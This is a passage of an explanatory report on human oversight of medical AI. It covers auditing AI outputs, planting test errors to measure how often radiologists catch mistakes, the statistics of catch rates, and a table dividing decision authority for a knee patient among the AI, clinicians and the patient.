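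Establishing the correct answer is the expensive part, since it may require surgery, months of follow-up or a panel of specialists. Even so, the hospital should investigate a random sample of the cases where the doctor and the AI agreed, as well as cases where they disagreed, because checking only disagreements would leave out the errors that both of them missed.

Someone other than the reviewing doctor has to look at results across many cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, to find patterns over time, and compliance oversight, to enforce the rules. In their radiology example, a radiologist corrects a report, a clinical safety officer watches for changes in the AI's performance, and a clinical lead can suspend the AI for certain uses. These roles have to be clear. When they applied their framework to hiring, Gaube and colleagues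 found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

A hospital can see from ordinary work when its reviewers override the AI even though it was right. But if the AI rarely makes mistakes, the hospital will take a long time to learn how well reviewers catch them. It can test them faster by planting wrong AI outputs in cases where it already knows the answer.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Sánchez cautions against applying these numbers directly to practice, partly because no hospital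 was using the simulated product.

Small tests of how often radiologists catch errors can mislead because the results are imprecise. Suppose a hospital plants 20 errors and its radiologists catch 12. The catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the radiologists might be missing most errors or catching more than three-quarters of them. If they catch 15 out of 20 after a training course, the hospital still can't conclude that the course helped. With 200 planted errors and 120 caught, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%.

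Testing reviewers with planted errors would take a manageable amount of time. A radiologist who checks 50 X-rays a day for 220 days a year sees 11,000. Planting an error in one of every 100 would provide 110 tests, which at four minutes each would take a little over seven hours a year. The tests might also keep reviewers alert, which would benefit patients but raise the catch rate above what it would be without the tests.

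Planted errors must never affect a patient's care. The safest method is to use anonymised old X-rays with known results. The software identifies each one as a test as soon as the doctor signs. Adding a false output to a current patient's record is riskier, because another doctor might act on it before anyone removes it. Emergency departments should run the tests in separate sessions, since even a few minutes spent on a test case could delay a real one.

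The tests also deceive doctors, at least briefly. Hospitals can make this fairer by telling staff that some cases are tests without saying which, and by agreeing beforehand who will see the results. Using the results to punish individual doctors would be unwise and unpopular. A doctor who fears missing a planted error has a reason to reject anything doubtful, which could raise the catch rate but also cause more wrongful overrides. A single year's 110 tests would also measure one radiologist's catch rate only to within about nine percentage points.

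### Dividing the knee patient's decisions

The table shows one reasonable way to divide authority for the 62-year-old with a painful knee.

| Decision | What the AI does | Who has the final say | What makes that authority real |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the X-ray shows | Reports clear images and defers doubtful ones | The radiologist for deferred images; the hospital, which sets the rule, for the others | The radiologist reads deferred images without seeing the AI's grade, and rereads a sample of the others |
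| Physiotherapy or surgery | Takes a history and sets out the options | The patient, though a surgeon may decline to operate | The doctor examines the knee and records an opinion before seeing the AI's |
| Which surgeon | Filters by expertise and insurance, then sorts by the patient's priorities | The patient | The patient can re-sort the list and add names from the family doctor |
| Whether to accept the cost | Drafts an estimate and checks it for missing fees | The patient | The hospital or insurer confirms the figure before the patient books |
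| Whether the insurer pays | Approves requests that meet the plan's rules | A clinician at the insurer, for any refusal | The clinician reads the file before the AI's recommendation and has no refusal target |
| Renewing naproxen | Renews within set limits | The doctor and patient, who agree on the limits in advance | The AI must pass the case back when it reaches a limit |

Before the hospital lets the AI report any X-rays alone, radiologists should read every image without seeing the AI's grade. Their readings would provide the figures for the deferral rule. Utah's pilots reduce doctors' involvement after a fixed number of patients, but it would be safer to reduce it only after good results. For example, if radiologists and follow-up found no disease in 300 knees that the AI had called normal, the true rate of missed disease would probably be below 1%.

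Suppose the AI is confident that a patient's knee is normal. The hospital tells the patient that no radiologist has looked at the X-ray, but that one will if the knee still hurts in six weeks.

For treatment decisions, the AI should show the doctor several suitable options instead of one. RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making* reports a trial that gave physicians one to four alternatives to their current plan, including in a case about referring a patient with hip arthritis for surgery. The trial's results challenge a well-known 1995 study suggesting that extra options overload doctors and make them stay with the existing plan.

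If the doctor recommends physiotherapy and the AI ranks surgery first, the hospital should find out why they disagree before recording whether the doctor corrected the AI or wrongly overrode it. If the AI missed the patient's heart condition, the doctor has corrected an error. If they disagree only because the doctor gives more weight to avoiding an operation, neither is wrong, and the patient should hear both arguments and choose.

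The patient chooses physiotherapy and takes naproxen for the pain. The AI renews the prescription within the limits that the doctor and patient have set. If a kidney test is overdue, the renewal request goes to the doctor, however confident the AI is.
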